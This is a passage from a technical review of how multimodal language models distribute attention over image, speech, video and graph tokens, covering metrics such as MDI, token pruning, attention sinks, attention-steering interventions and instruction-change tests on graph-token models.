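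Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested image models by placing pictures on larger white canvases, which usually adds image tokens but no content. On a sample of 1,000 image-question pairs, accuracy fell by at most about 10%, and it barely fell for models that process images at native resolution. Padding in only one direction lowered accuracy more, by 5–18%, even though it added fewer tokens. This is probably because very long or tall images have position encodings unlike those in training.

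Schild and de Melo still list dilution among three main causes of failure and show an example in which attention spreads over the blank area. But they chose such examples from cases where the answer had become wrong. Their padding results suggest dilution is at most a secondary cause.

When the extra tokens carry real detail, a larger number of them can improve the answers. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 models from two families on images resized to between 224 pixels and 8K. They fitted the share of wrong answers with

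$$L = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{R^\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $R$ is the number of image tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last term shrinks as the number of image tokens grows. The average attention weight on an image token can never exceed $1/R$, so its ceiling falls from 0.33% at 300 tokens to 0.033% at 3,000. Zhao and colleagues did not measure attention, but their result makes it hard to treat low per-token attention as a sign of poor image use. A model given a sharper picture may well have a higher MDI and answer more questions correctly.

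### The same passage as speech, page and text

Differences in token count don't explain all differences in attention. The best comparison comes from Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*. They gave models the same passages as speech, as an image of a page or as ordinary text, each followed by the same multiple-choice question. They measured attention at layer 2, and these are the results for two of their models:

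| Model | Form of the passage | Tokens | Attention share | Per-token attention | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 |
| | Page image | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 |
| | Page image | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 |

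In Qwen3-Omni, text gets about nine times as much attention per token as speech, partly because the speech takes 3.7 times as many tokens and partly because the text gets 2.5 times the total attention. The speech and the page have nearly equal token counts, but the speech gets more than twice the attention. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text and speech get similar total attention, so the per-token gap is almost entirely due to the difference in token count.

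Qwen3-Omni answers almost as many questions correctly from the page (31) as from the text (33), although the per-token attention differs about twentyfold. Some of these questions may be answerable without the passage, and attention at layer 2 may differ from attention in later layers. Still, a per-token gap this large evidently doesn't mean the model can't use the page.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of tokens given to PaliGemma while keeping their number constant. For each picture, they took eight meaningful words from the caption and replaced the image token closest to each word's vector with that word. Attention to those positions increased in early, middle and late layers, so the kind of vector affects attention even when the count stays the same.

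Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in "semantic density", the amount of meaning a token carries. They also say that the replacement preserved the meaning, which is doubtful because even the closest word can be a poor match for an image token. They argue that image tokens arrive already rich in meaning, so early layers attend to text, which still needs processing. Wu and colleagues argue instead that text gets attention because it is dense and image tokens are largely redundant. Since the explanation works equally well with the density reversed, it has little value until someone measures density independently of attention.

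In *MaLoRA*, some of the same researchers (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later suggested a more specific cause, that queries learned mostly from text match text keys better. They compared the keys of image and text tokens using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of vectors. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the distance was 0.94 between image and text keys but only 0.01–0.02 between two sets of the same kind. The explanation is plausible, but this separation alone doesn't show it, because two separate groups of keys can have equally high scores with a query. Their training method brings the groups closer and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all 14 benchmarks for three models. It also gives image and text tokens separate trainable adjustments, which may account for some of the gain.

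*Look on Demand* (2026) tries to rule out token count as the explanation by adding up the scores before the softmax, separately for text and image tokens. These sums are a poor test because they also depend on token count. Adding 1 to every score leaves all attention weights unchanged, but it raises the sum by 576 for an image of 576 tokens and by 50 for a question of 50 tokens. Comparing typical scores per token, for the same head and reading position, would be more informative.

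In the last layer of VideoLLaMA2, text receives the vast majority of attention. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) therefore discards the attention on text and compares only sound with video, though these two still differ in token count.

### High MDI where the image matters most

A high MDI does not necessarily mean that a model is ignoring the image. When Wu and colleagues grouped cases by MDI, removing the image lowered accuracy most, by 20 points, in the group with the highest MDI.

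They interpret this as misallocated attention, with the model giving the image too little attention where it needs the image most. But a loss of 20 points means that many of those answers did depend on the image. A simpler interpretation is that the model relied on a few image tokens while the average stayed low. For example, if the 10 patches that matter out of 3,584 each get 3% of the attention and the others get almost none, the image gets 30% in total but under 0.01% per token.

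Image size could also produce the pattern. Questions about small print or fine detail are hard to answer without the image, and they tend to come with large images, which take more tokens and so raise MDI. To support misallocation as the explanation, an experiment would have to increase attention to the relevant patches, change nothing else, and show that accuracy improves.

Separate evidence suggests that many image tokens are dispensable. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B are "dead", meaning they are nearly the same from one image to the next. Removing them raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas removing the same number of other image tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Low attention to such tokens doesn't hurt the model's performance, but the tokens still count in the denominator of per-token attention.

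### Dropping image tokens

Wu and colleagues propose token compression as a remedy for text dominance. Before the language model runs, their method keeps the image tokens that the image encoder's summary token attends to most and drops the others. Dropping 90% of the image tokens this way lowered the late-layer MDI from 15.63 to 3.46, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 33.23% to 33.70%. Dropping 90% at random lowered MDI by about as much, but accuracy fell to 30.29%.

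MDI fell because there were fewer image tokens, even though the image got less attention relative to text. With a tenth of the image tokens and unchanged attention shares, MDI would have fallen tenfold, to about 1.6. It fell only to 3.46, so the ratio of text attention to image attention must have more than doubled. In the August 2025 figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDI also fell, from 17.37 to 1.84, and AEI fell from 4.23 to 1.17, which together imply that the image had about 20% of the attention both before and after. The earlier version concluded from this drop that the model made better use of visual information, but it didn't report accuracy.

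The accuracy figures give little support to that conclusion either, since a gain of half a point without error bars is not evidence of better image use. The test does show that the choice of tokens matters, because informed and random dropping gave similar MDIs but accuracies more than three points apart. A further test on 500 MMBench questions had a similar outcome. Accuracy started at 73.4%, and informed selection scored 73.6% with 75% of the image tokens removed and 72.6% with 90% removed. Randomly dropping 75% gave 70.6%, only about 15 fewer correct answers than informed selection at the same rate.

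For video, they dropped half the tokens at an intermediate layer of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 2,000 questions, keeping the tokens that received the most attention lowered the late-layer MDI from 524 to 272 and raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Halving the token count would by itself lower MDI to 262. Keeping a random half lowered MDI to 314 and accuracy to 58%.

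## Where image and audio tokens are attended, and how models differ

Papers disagree about how attention to an image changes with depth. Huang and colleagues call it well documented that the image's share of attention is high in the first few layers and then drops sharply. They cite the work behind FastV, a method that drops image tokens after an early layer. *From Attenuation to Attention* (2026) reports the same decline over 500 randomly chosen examples. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that attention shifts from text tokens to image tokens in deeper layers. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) finds that attention to the image peaks in the middle layers.

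These studies measure different quantities, from different reading positions and in different models. Each difference explains part of the conflict between their results, but the most obvious one, whether a study measures total or per-token attention, explains less than one might expect.

### Total and per-token attention

For a given prompt, the number of image tokens is the same in every layer, so the image's share of attention and its attention per token follow curves of the same shape, and switching between them can't turn a fall into a rise. The two RAPT measurements compared earlier support this, since both are per-token figures, yet one rises with depth and the other falls.

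The choice does affect whether text or the image appears to lead. *Look on Demand* plots both measures for LLaVA-1.6-7B at the first generated token, on a set of school science questions. Per token, text is ahead in all 32 layers. In total, the image is ahead in the early layers, and text overtakes it further up. One chart suggests that text dominates throughout, the other that the image dominates first. (It is unclear whether the plotted values come from before or after the softmax, and only values from after it are shares of attention.)

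The same paper reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B the average score before the softmax was about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens. That ratio is hard to interpret because the tokens' relative weights depend on the difference between their scores. With scores of 5 and 2, the text token gets about 20 times the weight of the image token, but with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, which have the same ratio, it gets only about 1.35 times the weight.

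What can reverse the direction of a curve is the choice of tokens to leave out. Suppose the first token of the sequence acts as an attention sink and takes more attention in deeper layers:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 10% | 75% |
| Other text | 40% | 5% |
| Image | 50% | 20% |
| Image's share without the first token | 56% | 80% |

Across these layers, the image's share of all attention falls from 50% to 20%, while its share of the attention outside the sink rises from 56% to 80%. Attention to the image can therefore be correctly described as falling or rising, depending on whether the sink is counted. Counting or excluding the earlier words of a long answer can have a similar effect.

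### How much attention, and where in the image

Several reports of a peak in the middle layers concern which part of the image gets attention, not how much the image gets in total. *VIGOR*, for example, scores how well attention maps match the visual evidence. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) uses images that contain both the object a question is about and a distractor. It normalizes attention over all image tokens and then averages it inside a box around the target, so its score, like Peng and colleagues' ratio, doesn't depend on the image's total attention. The scores are generally highest in the middle layers, but the best layer varies a good deal from question to question.

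*VisiPruner* (2025) compares attention maps for the same image under different instructions. In shallow and deep layers, the image tokens that receive the most attention are in much the same places whatever the instruction, but in the middle layers they shift towards the areas the instruction is about. In the first layer, the last input token attends more to the lower half of the image, probably because those patches normally come last in the image sequence and so are closest to the text. A large share of attention to the image in early layers may therefore have little to do with the instruction.

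Sammani and Deligiannis measure an amount of attention, but in each layer they keep only the maximum over heads. A single head can set that maximum, so it can peak in the middle layers even if the average over heads declines from the first layer onward.

### Two reading positions in one model

The clearest evidence that the reading position matters comes from *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, which gives models four worked examples before the question. Each example consists of an image, a question and the correct answer, called its label. For 50 questions about realistic images, the researchers marked by hand the region that holds the evidence. They then measured attention from the labels of the worked examples and, separately, from the last token of the prompt. These are their approximate figures for Gemma-3-12B:

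| Reading position | Attention to | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of a worked example | Evidence in that example's image | 0.02–0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Last token of the prompt | Labels and evidence of the examples | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Attention from the labels peaks in the middle layers and falls more than tenfold by the late layers, while attention from the last token rises about tenfold over the same span. The shape of a layer-by-layer chart therefore depends on which of these positions the attention is measured from.

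The researchers conclude that the model infers the task from the examples in the middle layers but retrieves information from them too late, when it is no longer reliable. Their attempted remedy gives this conclusion limited support. Strengthening attention from the question to the relevant parts of the examples in later layers raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point on any of four tasks. If late access to the examples were the main obstacle, one would expect a larger gain, although a crude intervention might miss most of the benefit.

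### Qwen against Gemma

The same study compares how two models divide their attention between the text and the images of the worked examples. The task is to find the odd one out among coloured shapes, and only the examples show whether to go by colour or by shape. The study uses RAPT to measure attention from the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text gets more attention than images at every layer, and the example images get a negligible amount. In Gemma-3-12B, whether text or images get more attention alternates between layers.

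This contrast is narrower than the label "text-dominant" suggests, because the measurement leaves out the image that the question is about. When Wu and colleagues measured total attention over whole answers to ordinary image questions, more than half of the attention to the input in the same model's last layers went to images. Gemma 3's alternation may also be partly due to its design, which mixes layers that can attend only to the latest 1,024 positions with layers that can attend to the whole prompt. Four example images at 256 tokens each fill 1,024 positions, so in many layers the last token can't attend to the earliest examples.

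The difference in attention also doesn't correspond to a clear difference in performance. Both models did much worse with image examples than with the same examples written as text. Qwen scored 63.6% with images and 88.4% with text, and Gemma 72.9% and 91.4%. The researchers also tested the models with attention spread evenly over all image patches. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% in Qwen and from 72.9% to 50.6% in Gemma, close to what each scored without any examples. Qwen, the "text-dominant" model, therefore lost about as much as Gemma. The change presumably also made it harder for the models to read the image they were being asked about, so the examples alone can't explain the loss, but it shows that Qwen depended on which image patches it attended to.

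The task also affects which layers attend most to the image. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) measures the total attention that generated words give to the image. On CV-Bench 3D, which tests spatial understanding, this attention is mainly in the shallow layers and decreases with depth. On OCR-Bench, which tests reading text in images, it stays high through the middle and deep layers.

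Architecture may matter too. *SkyNative* (2026) describes a model for satellite and aerial images that has no separate image encoder. In the encoder-based models it was compared with, the image's share of attention drops quickly after the shallow layers, but in SkyNative it stays relatively high in most middle and deep layers. This is plausibly because, without an encoder, the language model has to do more of the visual processing itself. However, the models also differ in sequence length and in how they divide images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

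Even within one model, a late rise in attention can be misleading. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) studies models that take in sound and video. It finds that the last token's attention to sound and video tokens fades through the layers, then spikes for video at layer 31. The spike comes from a few video tokens, mostly at the start of a frame, which the paper identifies as attention sinks.

### When the model attends to the image during an answer

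All these curves average over the words of an answer or pick one position. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) instead follows attention from word to word. The researchers showed four models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. The models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, in a fixed form of words. At each step, the researchers added up the attention on each of four groups of tokens (the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far) and averaged it over all layers and heads. They then subtracted each group's average over the whole dataset, so their charts show changes over time, not absolute levels.

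Attention to the image was low to moderate during the words "The fruit in the image is", peaked when the model produced the name of the fruit, and dropped while the model answered the puzzle. When the instruction reversed the two tasks, the peaks changed places. With two questions about a chart, attention to the image peaked twice, once for each answer. Sammani and Deligiannis, by contrast, found that in long reasoning, attention to the image declined steadily after the first few tens of words. The two results are compatible because a model can return to the image when an answer needs it, even if later words attend to the image less on average.

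Attention to the image was high both when the model was about to produce "strawberry" and one step later, when "strawberry" was the latest input and the model was producing the next word. The query at that later step comes from the position of "strawberry", a word related to the picture. A study that matches attention to output words can therefore be off by one step.

To test whether the peaks matter, Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image in all layers and heads. In one version, they blocked it only from the position that produces the fruit's name. In the other, they also blocked it from every position between the image and that one. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

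| Attention to the image | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Blocked at the fruit's name, current position only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Blocked at the fruit's name, earlier positions too | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Blocked during the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

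Blocking at the peak lowered accuracy by 19 to 59 points, while blocking just before the peak did not reduce it. In both 7B models, blocking the earlier positions as well lowered accuracy by another 18 points. This suggests that some information about the fruit had reached the answer by the text-mediated route.

The remaining accuracy overstates how much image information reached the models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often answered with common fruits such as apple and banana, which were sometimes right. The Qwen models sometimes recovered once they could attend to the image again, and the automatic scorer accepted answers such as "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges". More than half of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's answers contained words from the puzzle, such as "money" as the name of the fruit in the image.

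In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues increased attention instead of blocking it. They paired each image with a caption that described a spatial relation wrongly, and asked the model to state both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the text for both and got both right in 21.3% of cases. They then increased its attention to the image at the first word of the image's relation, and to the text at the first word of the caption's relation, effectively by about elevenfold. Accuracy on the image's relation rose from 24.3% to 52.9%, and the model got both right in 49.8% of cases. When they increased attention to the image throughout the answer, the model got both right in 8.6% of cases.

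For this model and task, too little attention to the image at one moment was evidently part of the problem. This is stronger evidence of misallocated attention than a high MDI, because the experiment changed the attention and accuracy improved. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose attention already peaked on the right input at the right time, improved only from 50.7% to 53.4%. And because the method averages over layers and acts on all of them, it can't show at which depth the additional attention helped.

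### Speech gets more early attention than images

For audio, Park and colleagues measured how much attention text positions give to inserted tokens at layer 2 of Qwen3-Omni-30B, with 100 examples each of speech, images and video. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Input | Attention share | Median number of tokens | Approximate share per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 16.2% | 1,170 | 0.014% |
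| Images | 3.6% | 286 | 0.013% |
| Video | 3.9% | 1,728 | 0.002% |

Speech gets 4.5 times the share of attention that images get, but it also has about four times as many tokens, so the two get nearly equal attention per token. Token count can't explain the gap between speech and video, because video has more tokens than speech but gets about a quarter of the attention. The token counts for images and video come from separate samples, so the last column is approximate.

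The examples also differ in content and task. The earlier comparison avoids this by presenting the same passages as speech and as page images. Speech received 2.3 times the page's share of attention in Qwen3-Omni and 2.1 times in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and its share was larger for all 40 passages. In Phi-4, which is from a different model family, the ratio was only 1.1, although speech received 1.8 times as much attention per token. So speech seems to draw more early attention than the same words on a page, but how much more depends on the model.

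This matters for methods that discard inserted tokens after the first layers because they assume these tokens get little attention afterwards. Which tokens they keep also matters. Park and colleagues ranked the audio tokens by the attention the answer gave them up to layer 2, and again by the total over all 48 layers. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

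### Attention that is settled before the question

A better forecast is available before the language model runs. For each audio token $j$, Park and colleagues added up the attention it receives from all audio positions $A$, over every layer and head:

$$g_j = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in A} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

They then predicted $g_j$ from the vector $e_j$ that the encoder and projector produce for that token, using a single weighted sum:

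$$\hat{g}_j = w^\top e_j + b$$

They fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ once per model, typically on 120 clips, and tested them on 100 others. The rank correlation between predicted and measured attention was at least 0.69 in eleven of thirteen models, but 0.57 in Qwen2-Audio and 0.29 in Qwen-Audio-Chat. A small neural network reached at least 0.90 on these two, so the encoder outputs of both models also contain the information, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. Simpler signals such as loudness did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.31 in the seven models where the researchers compared them.

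The prediction also holds in late layers. For the deepest quarter of layers alone, the correlation was 0.78 in Voxtral, a speech model from Mistral, and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Leaving out the audio token with the most attention did not lower the correlation, so a single attention sink does not explain the result.

In these prompts the question comes after the audio, so the causal mask prevents $g_j$ from depending on the question. Park and colleagues tested whether attention from positions after the question depends on it, using Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They took 50 spoken passages, each with at least three questions, and measured attention from the last eight positions of the prompt. For each question, they selected the 25% of audio tokens that received the most attention.

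The average Jaccard overlap (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one) between selections for different questions on the same passage was 0.71, against about 0.14 for random selections. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.71 share 83% of their tokens, so changing the question replaced only about one in six of the most attended tokens. A neural network given the encoder output predicted this attention no better when it was also given the question.

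Much of the attention an audio token gets is therefore fixed before the model reads any question, so a high weight on a stretch of speech doesn't by itself show that the model used that stretch to answer the question. Better evidence would be a weight that changes when the question changes and the recording stays the same. The overlap could hide such changes in a few heads because it is a total over all layers and heads. The fixed prediction also predicted attention during the answer less well, with a correlation of 0.46 in Qwen3-Omni-30B.

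### The fixed tokens still matter

Attention that doesn't depend on the question can still mark tokens the model needs. Park and colleagues tested this by deleting the audio tokens with the highest predicted attention and comparing the damage with that from deleting other sets of the same size, including one with the same loudness distribution as the high-attention tokens.

Voxtral transcribed speech and was scored by word error rate, roughly the number of errors per word of the correct transcript. The rate was 7% with all the audio. Deleting the top 10% of tokens raised it by 53 percentage points more than deleting the loudness-matched set. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered multiple-choice questions, and deleting the top tokens again did more damage than deleting the matched set. The difference in accuracy reached 11 points when 35% of the tokens were deleted. Deleting the loudest tokens came closer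 to matching the damage in this model, and the difference was not statistically clear at two of the three deletion rates.

The content of the top tokens helps explain this. When the researchers kept only the top 10%, silence made up 1.8% of the kept tokens in a set of recorded talks, against 15.4% in a random selection. In read speech, words such as "the" and "of" made up 14.4%, against 29.1% at random. The model evidently attends to the parts of a recording that carry most of its content, and these are useful for many questions.

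The result of this test also depends on the positions from which attention is measured. For Phi-4, Park and colleagues fitted a second predictor to the attention from the last positions of the prompt. Deleting the tokens it ranked highest damaged transcription slightly less than deleting those it ranked lowest, the reverse of the result for $g_j$. The second predictor was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.59, which may partly explain the reversal. Most studies measure attention from the end of the prompt or from the answer, but here attention from the end of the prompt was the worse guide to which tokens mattered for transcription.

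### Heads whose attention to audio predicts a correct answer

Glazer and colleagues looked for individual heads whose attention to audio indicates whether the model is using it. They studied Qwen2-Audio-7B and R1-AQA, which adds reinforcement learning to the same base model. For each of the 1,024 heads, they recorded the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to the audio. They then calculated how strongly this share correlates with a correct answer over a set of multiple-choice questions, and called the 20 heads with the strongest correlations "audio specialists".

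The name is a little misleading. The selection ignores the sign of the correlation, so a head also qualifies if more attention to the audio goes with wrong answers. The researchers count such heads negatively when they combine all 20 into a "listening" score. A head that attends heavily to the audio on every question would not qualify, because its attention doesn't vary with correctness. The 20 heads lie in nine layers between 14 and 26 in Qwen2-Audio, and in ten layers between 16 and 30 in R1-AQA. None are in the early layers, where Park and colleagues found that speech drew a lot of attention in other models.

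On separate questions, the listening score predicted correct answers better than scores from random heads did. It was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer, which connects the score with the model's use of the audio, although Glazer and colleagues don't report how much higher. Clip length could contribute to both results, since a longer recording may get a larger share of attention just because it has more tokens.

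The researchers then used the heads to decide where to intervene. They ran each question twice, with the recording and with silence of the same length, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the last prompt token. They averaged this difference over the layers that contain specialist heads, giving more weight to layers with more of them, and added a multiple of it to the final hidden state. The intervention leaves the attention weights as they are and amplifies the difference that the audio makes. These are the accuracies on 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds:

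| Intervention | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 64.5% |
| Amplify the outputs of random heads | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Amplify the audio difference from the best single layer | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| Amplify the outputs of specialist heads | 54.3% | 67.8% |
| Amplify the audio difference from layers with specialist heads | 57.3% | 69.4% |

The gains of 8 and 5 points show that the hidden states held audio information that the models were not fully using. They are weaker evidence that these particular heads are special. When Glazer and colleagues used 20 random heads to choose the layers instead, accuracy still rose by about 2 points in each model. Twenty random heads would on average fall in about 15 of the 32 layers, including early ones, while the specialists are all in the middle and late layers. The specialists' advantage could therefore come partly from intervening at a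 better depth. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the specialists would separate the two explanations.

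## Attention to graph tokens when the instruction changes

If a model uses graph tokens to do what an instruction asks, and those tokens stay the same, its answer should change when the task changes but not when only the wording does. Zhang and colleagues tested this on six models that take in graph tokens, using an evaluation called GTEval. For two of the models, they also measured which parts of the prompt received attention.

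In their published examples, the four changed instructions are identical up to and including the graph tokens. The causal mask therefore keeps the graph tokens' hidden states the same under all four, and any adaptation to the instruction has to happen at later positions.

### Six models and four changes

All six models classify nodes, such as papers in a citation network. LLaGA receives a paper's text only through its graph tokens, while GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive it in the prompt. InstructGLM describes the links between nodes in words and fine-tunes the language model. GraphTranslator turns the output of a pretrained graph network into tokens. In GOFA, a language model interleaved with graph-network layers compresses the graph into vectors for a second language model.

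LLaGA's original instruction lists the classes and asks which one the centre node belongs to. In the published example, the centre node is a paper on hardware errors in neural networks, and its class is "cs.LG (Machine Learning)".

| Change | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Given a node-centered graph" becomes "Using the node-centric graph" | The correct class and no other |
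| Relabelling | "cs.LG (Machine Learning)" becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | The correct new class name, with no other new or old one |
| Reversing | The instruction asks for the "least probable" class | Anything except the original class on its own |
| Randomizing | "the ducks are planning to organize a concert in the park", followed by the list of classes | Any output that contains no class name |

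The researchers wrote ten versions of each change with help from ChatGPT, had experts check them, and ran the released models without further training. The reversing score covers only nodes that the model classified correctly under the original instruction. If $C$ is the set of those nodes and $k$ is the number for which the model still gives the original class, the score is

$$\text{Reverse} = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

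### Stable answers and unstable ones

These are some of the results, in percent. Cora has seven classes of computing papers, PubMed has three classes of diabetes papers, and OGBN-Arxiv has 40 classes of computer science papers.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Cora | 87.45 | 86.44 | 5.74 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| LLaGA | PubMed | 92.13 | 92.39 | 40.30 | 1.48 | 1.93 |
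| InstructGLM | PubMed | 91.87 | 55.05 | invalid | 9.46 | invalid |
| GraphGPT | PubMed | 80.71 | 74.21 | 57.74 | 40.63 | 58.27 |
| GraphGPT | OGBN-Arxiv | 62.50 | 39.80 | 21.46 | 27.68 | 99.00 |
| TEA-GLM | PubMed | 79.54 | 59.09 | 60.33 | 60.97 | 40.05 |
| GOFA | Cora | 68.91 | 67.70 | 72.49 | 2.03 | 4.48 |
| GraphTranslator | OGBN-Arxiv | 26.59 | 16.02 | 20.90 | 70.71 | 91.11 |

LLaGA does the same thing whatever the instruction. When asked for the least probable class on Cora, it still gives its usual class for more than 98% of the relevant papers, and when the instruction is about ducks, it still names a class in more than 99% of cases. GOFA handles new class names well but otherwise responds to changes as little as LLaGA does. GraphGPT adapts better to changed content, but it loses accuracy when only the wording changes. Zhang and Sun (2025) found in *TrustGLM* that shuffling the class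 names in the prompt also substantially lowered the accuracy of graph-token models.

High reversing scores are harder to interpret than low ones because an answer that changes out of confusion also counts as a success. On OGBN-Arxiv, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning lowered GraphGPT's accuracy from 62.50% to 39.80%, so the model kept at most 64% of its originally correct answers. When asked for the least probable class, it kept 72% of them. The scores varied a lot between wordings, but on this dataset the reversing score gives no evidence that GraphGPT understood "least probable". The evidence is stronger on PubMed, where the drop in accuracy from rephrasing was much smaller than the share of answers that changed under reversing.

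Further training supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with varied rephrased and relabelled instructions. GraphGPT's accuracy on rephrased instructions for OGBN-Arxiv rose to 67.19%, and its reversing score fell from 27.68% to 4.41%. Most of its apparent adaptation disappeared once its answers became stable, although the extra training may also have strengthened its tendency to give the usual class. LLaGA's relabelling score on Cora rose from 5.74% to 90.54%, while its randomizing score fell to zero.

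GPT-3.5 could follow the instructions without graph tokens. Given only the paper's text, it scored 92.92% on reversing and 97.40% on randomizing for Cora. But GPT-3.5 is a much stronger language model than those in the six systems, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of graph tokens. Running the same small language model without graph tokens would be a better control.

### Attention to the changed words

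Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the output words to the prompt in LLaGA and GraphGPT, under relabelling and reversing, on Cora. They averaged the weights over heads and layers separately for the first three, middle three and last three layers. They then grouped the weights by whether they fell on graph tokens, instruction tokens or "key tokens", the words that distinguish the changed instruction from the original, such as "least probable".

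Both models gave the graph tokens appreciable attention in all three bands. LLaGA gave the most attention to instruction tokens and the least to key tokens. GraphGPT gave key tokens a comparable amount under relabelling and more under reversing. The researchers suggest that LLaGA's pattern makes it dependent on instructions seen in training, and that GraphGPT's pattern is consistent with its better adaptation.

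That link is plausible, but two models can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways that could explain the difference in their behaviour. One is the text in the prompt. GraphGPT can classify a paper under new names from its title and abstract, without help from the graph tokens. LLaGA has to get everything about the paper from its graph tokens, which its projector learned to produce while the language model stayed frozen. The projector may have learned vectors that trigger a class name almost regardless of the question. TEA-GLM, which also has the text in its prompt, adapts about as well as GraphGPT, but the study has no attention measurements for it.

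The number of tokens in each group could also matter. "Least probable" is two words, whereas LLaGA's graph takes up 111 token positions, so totals and per-token averages could rank these groups differently. Under relabelling, the key tokens are the new class names. GraphGPT's other results use a version of Cora with 70 classes, while LLaGA's use the version with seven. If the attention measurements used the same versions, GraphGPT probably had many more key tokens than LLaGA.

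A test within one model would avoid most of these problems. Across thousands of papers, a researcher could compare the attention on "least probable" when the answer changes and when it doesn't. The researcher could then increase the attention weights on those words, as Gupta and colleagues did for images and captions, and check whether more answers change. Even this would miss an indirect effect, because the model may already have carried the meaning of "least probable" forward through a later word in the prompt.

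Treating all graph tokens as one group also hides which ones receive the attention. Some positions in LLaGA's graph sequence are blanks. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the fewer real nodes the sequence contained, the more attention went to two of these blanks. Appreciable attention to graph tokens can therefore include attention to positions that hold no paper. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) found that in Llama-2-7B, text tokens attended more to first-step neighbours than to second-step neighbours, a pattern that reflects the graph. However, it found that attention among the node tokens mostly followed their position in the sequence.

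### One image, two instructions

For images, there is some evidence that the task changes where in the picture attention falls. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows attention maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B for a street scene with a person and vehicles under two instructions, one asking for a general description and the other about a specific attribute.

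In layers 1 and 4, attention is spread over the road, vehicle and background under both instructions. Between layers 9 and 15, it narrows to the person and nearby vehicles. In deeper layers, attention stays on several foreground objects for the general description but concentrates on the person's body for the specific question.

The maps are illustrations rather than measurements over many images. They are consistent with *VisiPruner*'s claim that the instruction matters little in the early layers, but not with its claim that the same is true of the deep layers. Because deep layers can also contain attention sinks, a convincing test would measure the overlap between the two maps over many images and compare it with the overlap between maps for two wordings of the same question.

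GTEval has no equivalent measurement for graphs, because it compares groups of tokens rather than places within the graph. One could ask LLaGA for the class of a particular neighbour instead of the centre node and check whether attention moves to that neighbour. A change in wording can also alter the route information takes to the answer, which a map of attention to the inserted tokens would not show.

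### Rewiring the links

Zhang and colleagues' rewiring of citation links, which barely changed GraphGPT's accuracy on PubMed, used PRBCD, an attack that adds and removes links. They also ran it on two versions of Cora. As Zhang and Sun explain, it treats each possible change as a continuous quantity and uses gradients to find the most damaging changes within a budget. In GTEval, the budget for each node was equal to its number of links. These are the average accuracies before and after the attack:

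| Model | Datasets averaged | Original graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional graph neural network | Cora, Cora-70, PubMed | 63.30% | 16.70% |
| LLaGA | Cora, PubMed | 89.79% | 54.40% |
| GraphGPT | Cora-70, PubMed | 49.69% | 50.73% |
| TEA-GLM | Cora-70, PubMed | 45.82% | 45.80% |

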